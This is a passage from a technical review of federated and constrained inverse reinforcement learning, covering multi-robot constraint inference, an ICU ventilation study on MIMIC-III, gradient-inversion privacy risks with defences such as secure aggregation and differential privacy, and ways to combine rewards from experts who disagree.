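Two papers by Liu and Zhu, the main work on IRL by consensus, recover constraints along with rewards. For example, an operator who never drives the robot through a ward at night may be following a rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a simple reward plus hard constraints often describes such behaviour more compactly than a reward alone.

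Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a soft-optimal expert who obeys a limit on some cost behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert whose reward is the original reward minus a multiple of that cost. The right multiple depends on the dynamics and the limit, so the combined reward may not work when either changes.

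For example, suppose a shortcut through the ward is worth 2 more than the detour, but a rule allows it on at most 10% of trips. The rule cuts a soft-optimal operator's use of the shortcut from 88% of trips to 10%, and ordinary IRL explains the lower figure as a penalty of 4.2 for entering the ward. In a new building the detour is longer, so the shortcut is worth 5 more than the detour. With the old penalty, the robot would go through the ward on 69% of trips. A robot that had learned the reward and the limit separately could raise the penalty to 7.2 and keep to the rule.

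Learning the reward and the cost together is harder than learning either alone. If entering the ward has a reward of 1 and a cost of 4, the behaviour is the same as with a reward of 0 and a cost of 3. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many pairs of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Liu and Zhu's first method therefore makes the reward a weighted sum of one list of known features and the cost a weighted sum of another. This makes the inner part of the fitting problem strictly convex, so that part has at most one solution.

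This works only if the lists do not overlap, because an item on both, such as "entering the ward", would bring back the ambiguity. Strict convexity also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. If the experts never enter the ward, no finite penalty makes a soft-optimal policy avoid it completely, so the learned policies still have a small chance of breaking a rule.

### Rewards and constraints in two loops

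Liu and Zhu's 2022 method, D-ICRL, is for a group of experts who act at the same time in the same place, such as several robots crossing a room. The experts cooperate by maximising the sum of their rewards, and they never take an action with a positive cost. The clients, whom Liu and Zhu call learners, watch the experts without taking part.

Each recording shows all the experts, and each client holds some of the recordings. The clients' data come from a common source, unlike in the delivery example, where the three buildings had different operators and floor plans. The clients' best fits should therefore differ mainly by chance. The dynamics are also the same for every client, so adding clients cannot rule out any shaping terms.

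Let $w$ be the cost weights, each between 0 and 1, and let η contain the reward weights and the price of breaking a constraint. The clients solve

$$\max_w \sum_i F_i\big(w, \eta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \eta^*(w) = \arg\min_\eta \sum_i m_i\, G_i(\eta; w)$$

$F_i$ is the discounted log-likelihood of client $i$'s recordings. $G_i$ is a convex function that is smallest when the policy's reward features and total cost match those in client $i$'s recordings. Weighting each $G_i$ by $m_i$, the number of recordings client $i$ has, makes the inner problem the same as if all the data were in one place.

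The inner loop finds η by consensus:

$$\eta_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\eta_j - \alpha_k\, m_i \nabla G_i(\eta_i; w)$$

After $K$ inner rounds, the outer loop takes one step on the cost weights. Each client compares how often its recordings and the current policy trigger each cost feature, which gives an approximate gradient of its own likelihood. The step requires the whole group's gradient, so each client keeps a running estimate of it. In each outer round, the client averages this estimate with the other clients' estimates and adds the change in its own gradient since the previous round. It then moves its cost weights along the estimate and averages them with the other clients' weights.

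The running estimate has a similar purpose to SCAFFOLD's corrections. In the example with three clients in a line, following the estimate would bring all three clients to exactly 4, even at a fixed step size of 0.1.

Only the outer loop of this method needs a fully connected network, although Jiang and colleagues write that the method assumes one. In each round of the outer loop, every client has to receive messages from every other client, because their cost weights differ during training and the whole group runs the inner loop once for each client's version of those weights. The inner loop, where most of the communication happens, only needs doubly stochastic weights and a network that is connected over time.

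Jiang and colleagues also write that the method lacks convergence guarantees when reward and policy must be learned jointly under privacy and communication constraints. Liu and Zhu do prove convergence guarantees, but weak ones. The clients' cost weights converge to a common value, and the distance from a stationary point is eventually at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of inner rounds. Halving that bound requires raising $K$ to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Liu and Zhu list frequent communication as a limitation.

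### Three robots and four clients

Liu and Zhu tested D-ICRL on a 9 × 9 grid adapted from Scobee and Sastry. Three simulated experts had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other, and each move failed 20% of the time. Because the experts act jointly, this small grid has more than 387 million combinations of states and actions. Four clients held 10, 20, 30 and 40 recordings.

The pooled version of the method and two greedy methods each had all 100 recordings. The greedy methods, which add one constraint at a time, were also given the true reward.

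| | Return | False constraints | Missed constraints | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2,003 | – | – | 0% |
| D-ICRL, four clients | 1,873 to 1,891 | 0% | 18% | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| Pooled version | 1,885 | 0% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Greedy, maximum entropy | 1,162 | 18% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Greedy, causal entropy | 1,777 | 9% | 12% | 5.7% |
| Experts planning without the constraints | 19 | – | – | 100% |

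The client with only 10 recordings did as well as the pooled learner, so scattering the data barely hurt performance. It is less clear how much communication helped, because Liu and Zhu did not test a client training alone on its 10 recordings. The gap between the two greedy methods shows that causal entropy helps when moves can fail at random.

Most of the missed constraints forbid actions that the experts would rarely take anyway. Missing them does no harm on this grid, but it might on another grid where those actions are attractive.

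The learned reward was much less accurate than the behaviour. The distance between the learned and true reward weights, divided by the length of the true weights, was about 0.75, where a reward of zero everywhere would score 1. The pooled version scored 0.73, so distributing the training added little error. Part of the error may be in the reward's scale, which can't be inferred from experts who never make mistakes.

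In a second test, people steered two simulated drones to doors in opposite corners of a room. Two clients held nine recordings of the pair between them. The learned policies reached the doors without a collision 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the pooled version and 84% for the greedy method, which used the reward D-ICRL had learned.

### Learning from a stream of demonstrations

D-ICRL has to run a full inner loop before each outer step. If new recordings keep arriving, the next one may come before the clients have finished processing the last. The following year, Liu and Zhu presented a faster method, MA-BIRDS, in *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*. It makes the reward the outer problem and the constraints the inner one, the reverse of D-ICRL, and updates both once per round.

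In round $n$, each client receives one new recording, finds the soft-optimal policy $\pi_i$ for its current reward minus cost, and applies two updates. Written so that costs are subtracted from the reward, they are

$$w_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, w_j + \alpha_n \big(\mu(\pi_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)$$

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\, \theta_j + \beta_n \big(\hat g_i - g(\pi_i)\big)$$

Here $\mu(\pi_i)$ is the discounted total of the cost features under the policy, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the same total in the client's last $l$ recordings. The terms $g(\pi_i)$ and $\hat g_i$ are the corresponding totals of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$. If the policy enters the ward more often than the experts do, the first update raises the cost of the ward. The second update is the usual IRL gradient step.

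The name "single loop" is not quite accurate, because each client still has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem in every round to find $\pi_i$. F-ML-IRL, by contrast, improves its policy only once per step.

No client needs to hear from all the others, but the weights must be doubly stochastic and the network must be connected over time.

MA-BIRDS also allows a neural-network reward, but the cost must still be a weighted sum of known features. This makes the best cost weights unique for any given reward, but it doesn't determine how much of the experts' behavior to attribute to the reward and how much to the cost. A flexible enough network could represent the reward minus the cost by itself, leaving the cost at zero.

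### What the streaming method guarantees

With streaming data, the usual measure of success is *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed parameters in hindsight. That is too hard to bound when the loss is not convex, so Liu and Zhu use *local regret*. In each round, it is the squared length of the average gradient of the last $l$ losses:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{k=0}^{l-1} \nabla L_{n-k}(\theta_n)\Big\|^2$$

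A small value means the current reward is close to a stationary point for recent data. Liu and Zhu prove three results for $M$ rounds, assuming the step sizes shrink as $n^{-\eta_1}$ and $n^{-\eta_2}$, with both exponents between ½ and 1.

1. The clients' rewards, costs and policies converge to each other, about as fast as the step sizes shrink.
2. The average local regret is at most $O(M^{\eta_1-1} + M^{\eta_2-1} + M^{-1}) + 2C^2/l$, where $C$ limits the size of the gradients.
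3. The sum over all rounds of the squared expected cost is $O(M^{\eta_2}+1)$. It grows more slowly than $M$, so the average per round goes to zero.

Choosing the exponents involves a trade-off, because steps that shrink faster bring the clients to agreement sooner but slow learning. At $\eta_2 = 0.75$, halving the bound on the average squared cost takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The abstract omits the last term of the regret bound, which does not shrink with more rounds. Since the squared gradient never exceeds $C^2$, the bound is useful only if the window length $l$ is more than 2. With a window of 20 recordings, the term is a tenth of $C^2$, and it goes to zero only if the window keeps growing. For linear rewards, Liu and Zhu prove the stronger result that the average squared difference in true return between the learned policy and the experts goes to zero.

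### Patrols and drones

In the first experiment, two patrollers swap positions on a grid while avoiding obstacles and each other. Two evaders, who are the clients, watch them in order to slip past. Liu and Zhu warn that poachers could use the method this way against park rangers. Liu and Zhu compared MA-BIRDS with pooled methods after 40 demonstrations. Times are relative to MA-BIRDS.

| | Success rate | Violation rate | Time per round | Time to 90% success |
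|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-BIRDS, two clients | 96.0%, 95.5% | 4.0%, 4.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Same method, pooled data | 96.0% | 4.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Double loop, as in D-ICRL | 98.5% | 1.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Greedy, with the true reward | 0% | 100% | 64 | Not reached |

Updating once per round is much faster, but the double loop broke the constraints less than half as often. Liu and Zhu call the methods on par, which is fair for the success rates. The greedy method failed because it adds only one constraint per round, and by the end it had still missed 75% of the constraints.

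The second experiment again used human-controlled drones, but with four clients that each received one recording per round. All four reached a success rate of about 97%. The double loop reached 97.5% but took nearly ten times as long per round.

### When the experts do not form one team

Neighbour averaging doesn't require a common source of data. The theory Nedić and colleagues survey covers any set of convex local losses, and with a linear reward each client's negative log-likelihood is convex even if clients have different buildings and experts. Clients with separate experts could therefore fit a linear reward this way if each computes gradients with its own dynamics. Liu and Zhu don't cover that case in their guarantees or experiments, and they assume that the experts cooperate. Liu and colleagues list competing experts, such as drivers in heavy traffic, as an open problem.

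Experts with different aims may still obey the same constraints. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that relies on this overlap. It treats a new policy as safe if its feature totals are a weighted average of those in the experts' demonstrations, so it requires no knowledge of the experts' aims. In a federation, each client would only have to share its feature totals. However, the method treats any policy outside those averages as unsafe, which can make a robot perform very poorly on a new task.

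## Has it worked on hospital records, and do the records stay private?

Almost all the experiments so far took place in simulators, where the researchers knew the true reward. Intensive care records contain real decisions by doctors, but nobody knows the reward behind them. Doctors repeatedly decide whether to keep a patient on a ventilator and how much sedative to give. Taking a patient off too early can hinder recovery, and waiting too long raises the risk of infection. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation* (2019) applied IRL to these decisions without federation. In *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Therapeutic Interventions over ICUs with Noisy Labels*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues later spread the training over several clients with a method called FERRY.

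### How FERRY trains

A state in FERRY lists a patient's age, weight and physiological measurements at a given hour. Each of the eight actions combines a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four sedative levels.

The IRL part comes from AVRIL, a single-client method by Chan and van der Schaar. It learns a probability distribution over rewards instead of one reward. Some rewards explain the doctors' choices better than others, and the *posterior* $p(R \mid D)$ gives the probability of each reward $R$ after seeing the demonstrations $D$. The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so AVRIL uses a *variational* approximation. It takes a simpler distribution $r_\varphi$ with adjustable parameters φ and brings it as close to the posterior as possible:

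$$\min_\varphi D_{KL}\big(r_\varphi(R)\,\|\,p(R \mid D)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. At the same time, AVRIL trains a network of Q-values to make the doctors' actions likely and to keep the rewards its Q-values imply, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, probable under $r_\varphi$. The next state $s'$ and action $a'$ come from the log, so a hospital never has to try out a half-trained policy on patients.

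FERRY adds weights that favour the worst-served client:

$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i f_i(\theta)$$

Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss, and the weights $\lambda_i$ sum to 1. The maximum shifts weight to the clients with the highest losses. For the two one-dimensional losses used earlier to illustrate client drift, the plain average is lowest at 0.833, where the clients' losses are 0.35 and 0.07. The worst-case solution is 0.691, where both losses are 0.24. The first client's loss falls, but the average loss rises from 0.21 to 0.24.

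The server identifies the worst-served clients by sending an averaged model to every client and collecting the loss from each. Cao and colleagues also state an objective that weights clients by their number of records, but they do not explain how the two sets of weights relate.

Mislabelled records also cause high losses, which makes worst-case training sensitive to noise, as Cao and colleagues point out in slides for a 2025 talk. If a hospital's staff often enter the wrong sedative dose, no policy can predict its records well, and the weights would give that hospital more and more influence. FERRY therefore trains two copies of the network at clients with suspiciously high losses. One copy starts from the server's model and the other from the client's own model from the previous round. The loss penalises disagreement between the copies, and training favours records with low losses, which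 are more likely to be correct.

A high loss can also come from unusual patients, or from doctors who have good reasons to treat them differently, so the filter might discard the records that the worst-case weights are supposed to protect. Cao and colleagues tested the filter only on labels they had corrupted themselves.

### Results

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Cao and colleagues kept the 3,545 patients who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and later left hospital. They divided 2,836 of them among eight clients and used the other 709 for testing. They set training to run for 100 rounds, with 3,000 local iterations between averaging steps. The table shows how often each method chose the same action as the doctors.

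| Method | Training data | Ventilator | Sedative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERRY | Eight clients | 96.76% | 94.31% | 91.75% |
| FERRY without the noise filter | Eight clients | 96.21% | 91.69% | 89.16% |
| AVRIL | Pooled | 96.38% | 96.71% | 93.43% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | Pooled | 85% | 58% | 55% |
| Federated fitted Q-iteration | Eight clients | 71.89% | 16.89% | 14.38% |

The 36.75% improvement over "other state-of-the-art baselines" reported in the abstract is the gap in percentage points between FERRY and fitted Q-iteration, an offline reinforcement-learning method that searches for treatments with a high score on a hand-written reward. Fitted Q-iteration isn't designed to copy doctors, so it would lose points in this table even for finding better treatments than theirs. AVRIL on pooled data is a much fairer comparison. It scored 1.7 points higher than FERRY, so by this measure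 keeping the data apart lowers performance only slightly.

The noise filter also reduced the number of rounds needed to reach 85% joint accuracy from 47 to 34. When Cao and colleagues switched 40% of the training labels to the opposite action, FERRY scored 90.8% with the filter and 83.3% without it. With 50% switched, it scored 67.1% with the filter and 36.7% without it. With 20% switched, both versions did slightly better than on the original labels, so differences of about a point are probably due to chance. The worst-client weights raised accuracy at the lowest-scoring client, especially as the noise increased.

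Cao and colleagues do not report how well a client would have done by training only on its own patients, about 355 per client. The results therefore show that federated training can nearly match pooled training, but not whether any client gained by joining.

### Eight "hospitals" from one

All the records in MIMIC-III come from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which treated the adult patients between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). FERRY's eight "hospitals" are subsets of these records, and Cao and colleagues do not say how they chose the subsets. If they assigned patients at random, the clients' data would be close to i.i.d., and most of the difficulties described in the earlier sections would hardly arise.

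Even within this hospital, the records could have been split in a harder way, by care unit. Johnson and colleagues list five adult units with very different patients. Diseases of the circulatory system were the main diagnosis in 79% of stays in the cardiac surgery recovery unit, but only 14% in the medical unit.

Real hospitals differ more. Sheikhalishahi, Schwinn and colleagues note in *Federated Learning for Predictive Analytics in Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation* that current prediction models have trouble generalising between MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, and eICU, which covers intensive-care units across the United States. Suitable data for a better test have existed since at least 2019, when *Federated and Differentially Private Learning for Electronic Health Records* used 31 real hospitals from eICU as clients, though it predicted deaths and long stays rather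 than inferring rewards.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. A test patient's records cover about 96 hours, so FERRY disagrees with the doctors roughly eight times per patient. Eight disagreements about minor dose changes would be harmless, but one about when to take the patient off the ventilator might not be. Treatment also changes slowly. If the settings changed eight times in those 96 hours, a rule that repeated the previous hour's settings would be right about 92% of the time. Cao and colleagues do not report the accuracy of such a rule.

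Agreement with doctors does not show that the reward is right, since many rewards lead to the same policy. It also does not show that patients would do better. The data include only patients who left hospital alive, which excludes the cases where a doctor's decision may have contributed to a death.

### What an update reveals

Cao and colleagues write that patient privacy is preserved because only model parameters leave the hospital. One reason to doubt this for IRL is that the reward gradient is the expert's discounted feature totals minus the policy's, and the expert's totals summarize the private records.

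Suppose the reward has one feature per state, a client has a single demonstration, and γ = 0.9. Each visit to a state at step $t$ adds $0.9^t$ to that state's total. If a state's total is 1.729, the expert was there only at steps 0 and 3, because $1 + 0.729 = 1.729$ and no other set of steps gives exactly this total, however long the demonstration is. Rounding can create ambiguity, since visits at steps 2, 6 and 9 give 1.7289, which also rounds to 1.729, but clients normally send more than three decimals. The server could reconstruct the whole route by decoding every state's total.

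To do this, the server has to remove the policy's part of the gradient. It can calculate that part if the client uses exact averages and the server has access to the client's dynamics and starting states. If the client samples a policy trajectory instead, the result is noisy. For example, if the sampled trajectory visits the same state at steps 0 and 5, the difference between the totals is 0.139. But the client draws a new sample in every round while its demonstration stays the same, so over 200 rounds the server could average away most of the noise. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks on other kinds of models that use information leaked over several rounds.

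A client with many demonstrations is safer, because an average over all of them describes the expert's habits without giving away a particular run.

Extra local steps give less protection than one might expect. In the two-action example, the first client starts at θ = 0 and sends back 0.40 after two steps. A server that knows the step size can try every possible rate of choosing the better action, and only 73% leads to 0.40. Local steps hide more when they depend on random choices the server can't see, such as which demonstration the client drew at each step.

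### Attacks on neural networks

A neural network's gradient is not a simple list of totals, so attackers use *gradient inversion*, searching for data that would have produced the update they observed. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on simulated household robots that navigate by camera. A trained attack model used the gradients of a robot's policy network to recover essentially every action and a recognisable version of the camera images, in rooms that were not in the attack model's training data.

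The softmax makes actions easy to recover from gradients. If a policy gives each of five actions a probability of 20%, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability in the last layer is proportional to +0.8 for that action and −0.2 for each of the others, so the difference in sign reveals which action was chosen. IRL methods that fit a policy to recorded actions produce gradients of the same form. However, Bhujel and colleagues assume the server receives a separate gradient for every time step, in order. A FERRY client reports only the combined result of 3,000 iterations, which should be far harder to invert.

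Value networks also leak training data, which matters for F-ML-IRL because its clients send Q-values along with the reward. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) reconstructs states, actions and rewards from the gradients of a value network. Many combinations of these produce the same gradient, so the attack rules out the ones that violate the environment's dynamics. It needs some prior knowledge, which was 0.3% of the training data in the paper's experiments. For hospital data, He and Anle suggest that an attacker could get this knowledge from public data sets.

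Hospital records are mostly tables of numbers, and the strongest attack on such data requires a dishonest server. In a network's first layer, a record's contribution to the weight gradients equals the record itself multiplied by its contribution to the bias gradient. If only one patient activates a unit, and the gradients are 1.42 for age, 1.76 for heart rate and 0.02 for the bias, division gives an age of 71 and a heart rate of 88. If several patients activate it, division gives only a mixture of their records. In the attack described in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the server sends out weights constructed to divide the records into ever narrower slices, and a test confirms when a slice contains exactly one record. This recovers exact records even from large batches. The attack assumes that clients don't inspect the model they receive and that each returns a single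 gradient over all its data, so it would not work on FERRY without changes.

There is also evidence that the danger is smaller in practice. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) conclude that an honest but curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned vision models, even if a client trains on one image at a time. They leave open whether this holds for other data, including tables.

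In 2023 IMY, the Swedish data-protection authority, assessed a plan by two healthcare providers to train a joint model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. It judged that either provider could, with some effort, extract personal data from the other's contribution, so the training counted as disclosing patient data. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended, but Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning.

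### Hiding each client's update

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 4, 7 and 1, and the secret numbers are 50 for the first and second clients, −20 for the first and third, and 13 for the second and third. The clients send 4 + 50 − 20 = 34, 7 − 50 + 13 = −30, and 1 + 20 − 13 = 8. These messages look random, but they sum to 12, the same as the updates. Homomorphic encryption also hides the individual updates, because the server adds them up in encrypted form and only the clients can decrypt the result.

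Neither technique protects the sum of the clients' updates. With two clients, as in the Swedish project, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Adding clients helps only with features that several of them share. If only the hospital has beds on wheels, the summed gradient for that feature is just the hospital's gradient.

Some of the methods described earlier are also hard to combine with secure aggregation. FERRY's server needs each client's loss to set the weights. Millard and Baheri say it is essential to prevent any leakage about a client's environment, but their server has to see every client's reward because the Wasserstein barycentre it computes is not a sum.

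### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about a single record, even from the finished model. A randomised training procedure $A$ is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O]$$

At ε = 1, one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the factor is 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Clients usually provide the guarantee by limiting the size of their updates and adding random noise.

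In the example with one feature per state, each demonstration's totals sum to at most 10. Replacing one of 100 demonstrations therefore changes the client's average totals by at most 0.2, summed across states. Adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 to each state's average gives ε = 1. A client with only one demonstration would need a standard deviation of 28 for the same ε, which would hide the 1.729 and all the other averages.

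If the reward is linear, the client has to add this noise only once. The expert's totals are constants in the gradient, so the client can reuse the noisy totals in every round without revealing anything more, provided it did not estimate its dynamics from the same records. If the reward is a neural network, the client has to add fresh noise in every round, and the privacy losses accumulate.

Privacy also depends on what counts as one record. If one operator supplied all 100 demonstrations, hiding any single demonstration does not hide the operator's habits. Hiding a whole hospital among eight would take so much noise that little could be learned from the data.

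Gong and colleagues added differential privacy to federated IRL for intensive care. Each unit trains a network on its clinicians' trajectories with a differentially private IRL algorithm, and the units then combine their networks. Gong and colleagues report superior performance on real medical data, but that result means little without the value of ε, the bound on privacy loss, for the whole training run. FERRY, which came later from an overlapping group of researchers, does not add noise for differential privacy.

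In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), Sharma, Pajula and colleagues measured how both kinds of protection affect predictive performance. They predicted heart attacks and heart failure from the health records of 660,427 people, divided among four Swedish counties. The task was ordinary prediction rather than IRL, but the training also used federated averaging. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who later falls ill than to one who doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the model flags.

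| | No protection | Differential privacy | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, AUC | 0.680 | 0.657 | 0.686 |
| Neural network, sensitivity | 18.4% | 7.9% | 19.0% |
| Neural network, training time | 10.5 hours | 17.4 hours | 17.7 hours |
| Logistic regression, AUC | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.664 |
| Logistic regression, sensitivity | 20.4% | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| Logistic regression, training time | 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |

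Encryption did not reduce accuracy. It increased the neural network's update to 5.4 megabytes, although the network has only 66 parameters. Encrypting and decrypting an update took about 0.02 seconds, so most of the seven extra hours must have another cause.

The noise made the models miss many more of the future cases, a larger decline than the AUC shows. It affected the logistic regression most, even though Sharma and colleagues set that model's ε to 10,000, which offers no meaningful privacy protection. They used ε = 1 for the neural network, but the clients added noise in each of 250 rounds. If ε = 1 applies to each round, the simplest way of adding up the privacy losses gives a total ε of 250 for the whole run.

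Noise is nevertheless effective against the attack on household robots. Bhujel and colleagues found that differentially private training with ε between 1 and 10 reduced the share of actions the attack recovered from 99.9% to about 20%, no better than guessing among five actions. Deleting 90% of the gradient's entries had almost no effect on the attack. They did not measure how well the robots still navigated with the noise, and they had trained the attack only on gradients without noise.

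Forsgren and Brännvall (2026), in *Research on Practical Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, report better accuracy when clients combine added noise with secure aggregation. If the server sees only the sum of eight clients' updates, the noise from all eight helps hide each record. Each client then needs to add only about a third as much noise as it would alone, provided that the others add theirs.

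### What the finished reward gives away

Even if nobody can reconstruct a record, the reward itself may be sensitive. A hospital's reward could show how the hospital weighs a patient's comfort against the cost of another day in intensive care. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, treats protecting reward functions as a separate problem. Releasing only the policy may not keep the reward private. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) uses IRL to test how much a released policy reveals about it.

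Secure aggregation cannot hide a client's aims if the final model reveals them, and differential privacy for single demonstrations is designed to preserve what the demonstrations have in common. In the two-action example, the first client knows that its own expert picks the better action 73% of the time, and the finished reward reveals that the two experts average 80.5%. The client can therefore work out that the other expert's rate is 88% without seeing any updates.

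## What should be learned when the experts want different things?

The methods described so far assume that the experts share one reward, but real operators will rarely agree exactly. Learning one reward still works fairly well when their aims differ slightly, but if their aims conflict, someone has to decide what the clients should learn instead.

### Experts who almost agree

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, treat small differences in aims as noise. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with common weights $w^*$, but expert $i$ acts on

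$$w_i = w^* + \eta_i$$

where the $\eta_i$ are independent draws from one distribution. Each expert behaves optimally for $w_i$, and the learner wants a policy that does well under $w^*$. To justify calling the differences noise, they borrow an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. People who share a grammar still make slips when they speak, and people who share moral rules may likewise apply them imperfectly.

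The benchmark is the *uniform mixture*, a policy that picks one expert at random and imitates that expert for a whole run. With enough data, maximum-entropy IRL on pooled demonstrations produces a policy that achieves the same reward under $w^*$ as the mixture, because it matches the experts' average feature totals. Maximising the joint objective $L(\theta)$ with a linear reward also produces such a policy if the clients have the same dynamics and starting states.

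The guarantee requires a lot of data. With five features, γ = 0.9 and one trajectory per expert, the theorem requires about 133,000 experts to bring the learned policy's total reward within 1 of the mixture's, which could be as high as 22, with 95% confidence. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that one data set of ethical decisions covers 1.3 million people. A group of hospitals is much smaller, but each hospital could supply many trajectories, which reduces the sampling error in the same way.

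The mixture itself is good if the noise is small. Let $\mu_i$ be the feature totals of expert $i$'s policy and $\mu^*$ those of the best policy for $w^*$. Expert $i$'s policy is at least as good as the best policy when $w_i$ is the judge, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$w^{*\top}(\mu^* - \mu_i) \le \eta_i^\top(\mu_i - \mu^*)$$

The left side is the expert's loss under the common reward, and the right side shrinks as the noise decreases. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average loss is at most of order $d\sigma$. Adding experts does not reduce it, because the new experts make the same kinds of errors.

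Even a better algorithm cannot always improve on this. Suppose there are three actions and two features. One action scores moderately on both features, and each of the others scores well on one and badly on the other. If the common reward weighs the features equally, the moderate action is best. But most individual experts lean towards one feature, and the scores can be chosen so that exactly a third of the experts prefer each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features with the actions' roles rotated. A different $w^*$ now makes a different action best but still splits the experts into equal thirds, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data. They prove that, on such a problem, every algorithm has at least one possible $w^*$ for which it does no better than the uniform mixture.

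When the data do determine the best action, a method can sometimes find it. For problems with one state, Noothigattu and colleagues assume Gaussian noise of known size and search for the weights that would make each action the favourite of the observed share of experts. This search is convex if the actions' features differ in enough independent ways, which takes at least $m-1$ features for $m$ actions. In simulations with 500 experts and three actions like those above, the compromise was often the least popular action. The method still found it every time, except when almost nobody chose it or the noise was very large. Noothigattu and colleagues know of no such method for problems with many states.

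### Ten clients who disagree

A larger disagreement looks quite different. In an illustrative example, ten clients each have many recordings of a choice between two actions, X and Y. Six clients choose X 60% of the time, and the other four choose Y 95% of the time.

Fitted separately, each of the six gets a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of X, and each of the four gets a gap of 2.94 in favour of Y. The average gap for X over Y is

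$$\frac{6 \times 0.41 - 4 \times 2.94}{10} = -0.93$$

If the clients maximise the joint likelihood instead, the fit depends on the overall share of X, which is 38%. The gap is then log(0.38/0.62) = −0.49. Both methods favour Y, although most clients favour X.

Both methods treat consistent behaviour as strong preference. Suppose the six had a rationality of 0.25 and the four a rationality of 3. With the same recordings, the true gaps would then be 1.62 in favour of X for the six and 0.98 in favour of Y for the four, and the average would favour X by 0.58.

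Other ways of combining the clients give other answers:

| Method | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average the separately fitted rewards | Y | The fitted rewards share a common scale |
| Maximise the joint likelihood | Y | Every recorded choice counts equally |
| Rescale each client's rewards to run from 0 to 1, then average | X | Every client has equally much at stake |
| Let each client cast one vote | X | Strength of preference does not matter |
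| Fit one reward per cluster | X for six clients, Y for four | The clusters can act separately |
| Fit personal rewards around a shared mean | X for six clients, Y for four | The clients' rewards are similar, and clients can act separately |

### The case for adding rewards up

The best-known argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility depends only on theirs. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each member's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for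 those outcomes, and the same is true of the group. The group's utility is therefore a function of the members' utilities that always maps midpoints to midpoints, and such a function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Expected discounted reward behaves in the same way, so the argument carries over to clients' rewards, but it does not determine the weights. Multiplying one client's reward by ten leaves that client's ranking of gambles unchanged but gives it ten times as much influence on an unweighted average. Someone has to choose a common scale, because the fitted rewards do not provide a reliable one.

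Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion by considering what the data can determine. Adding a constant to a person's reward doesn't change their choices, so a sensible rule for combining rewards should rank the options the same way whatever those constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards, possibly with a constant added, do this.

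Maximising the worst-off client's reward fails the requirement that adding a constant to one client's rewards should not change the choice. Suppose one client's rewards for X and Y are 0.41 and 0, and another's are 0 and 2.94. The rule chooses Y if 5 is added to both of the first client's rewards, but X if 5 is added to both of the second client's.

The proof assumes that everyone's choices follow the same model with the same rationality, so only the constants are unknown. If each person's rationality is also unknown, a plain average fails the same test, as it does for the ten clients.

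Rescaling every client's rewards to the range 0 to 1 gives a definite answer. With two actions, this amounts to a majority vote. With more than two, it keeps some information about strength of preference, but it gives a client who hardly cares about the outcome as much influence as one with a lot at stake.

### When people also disagree about the facts

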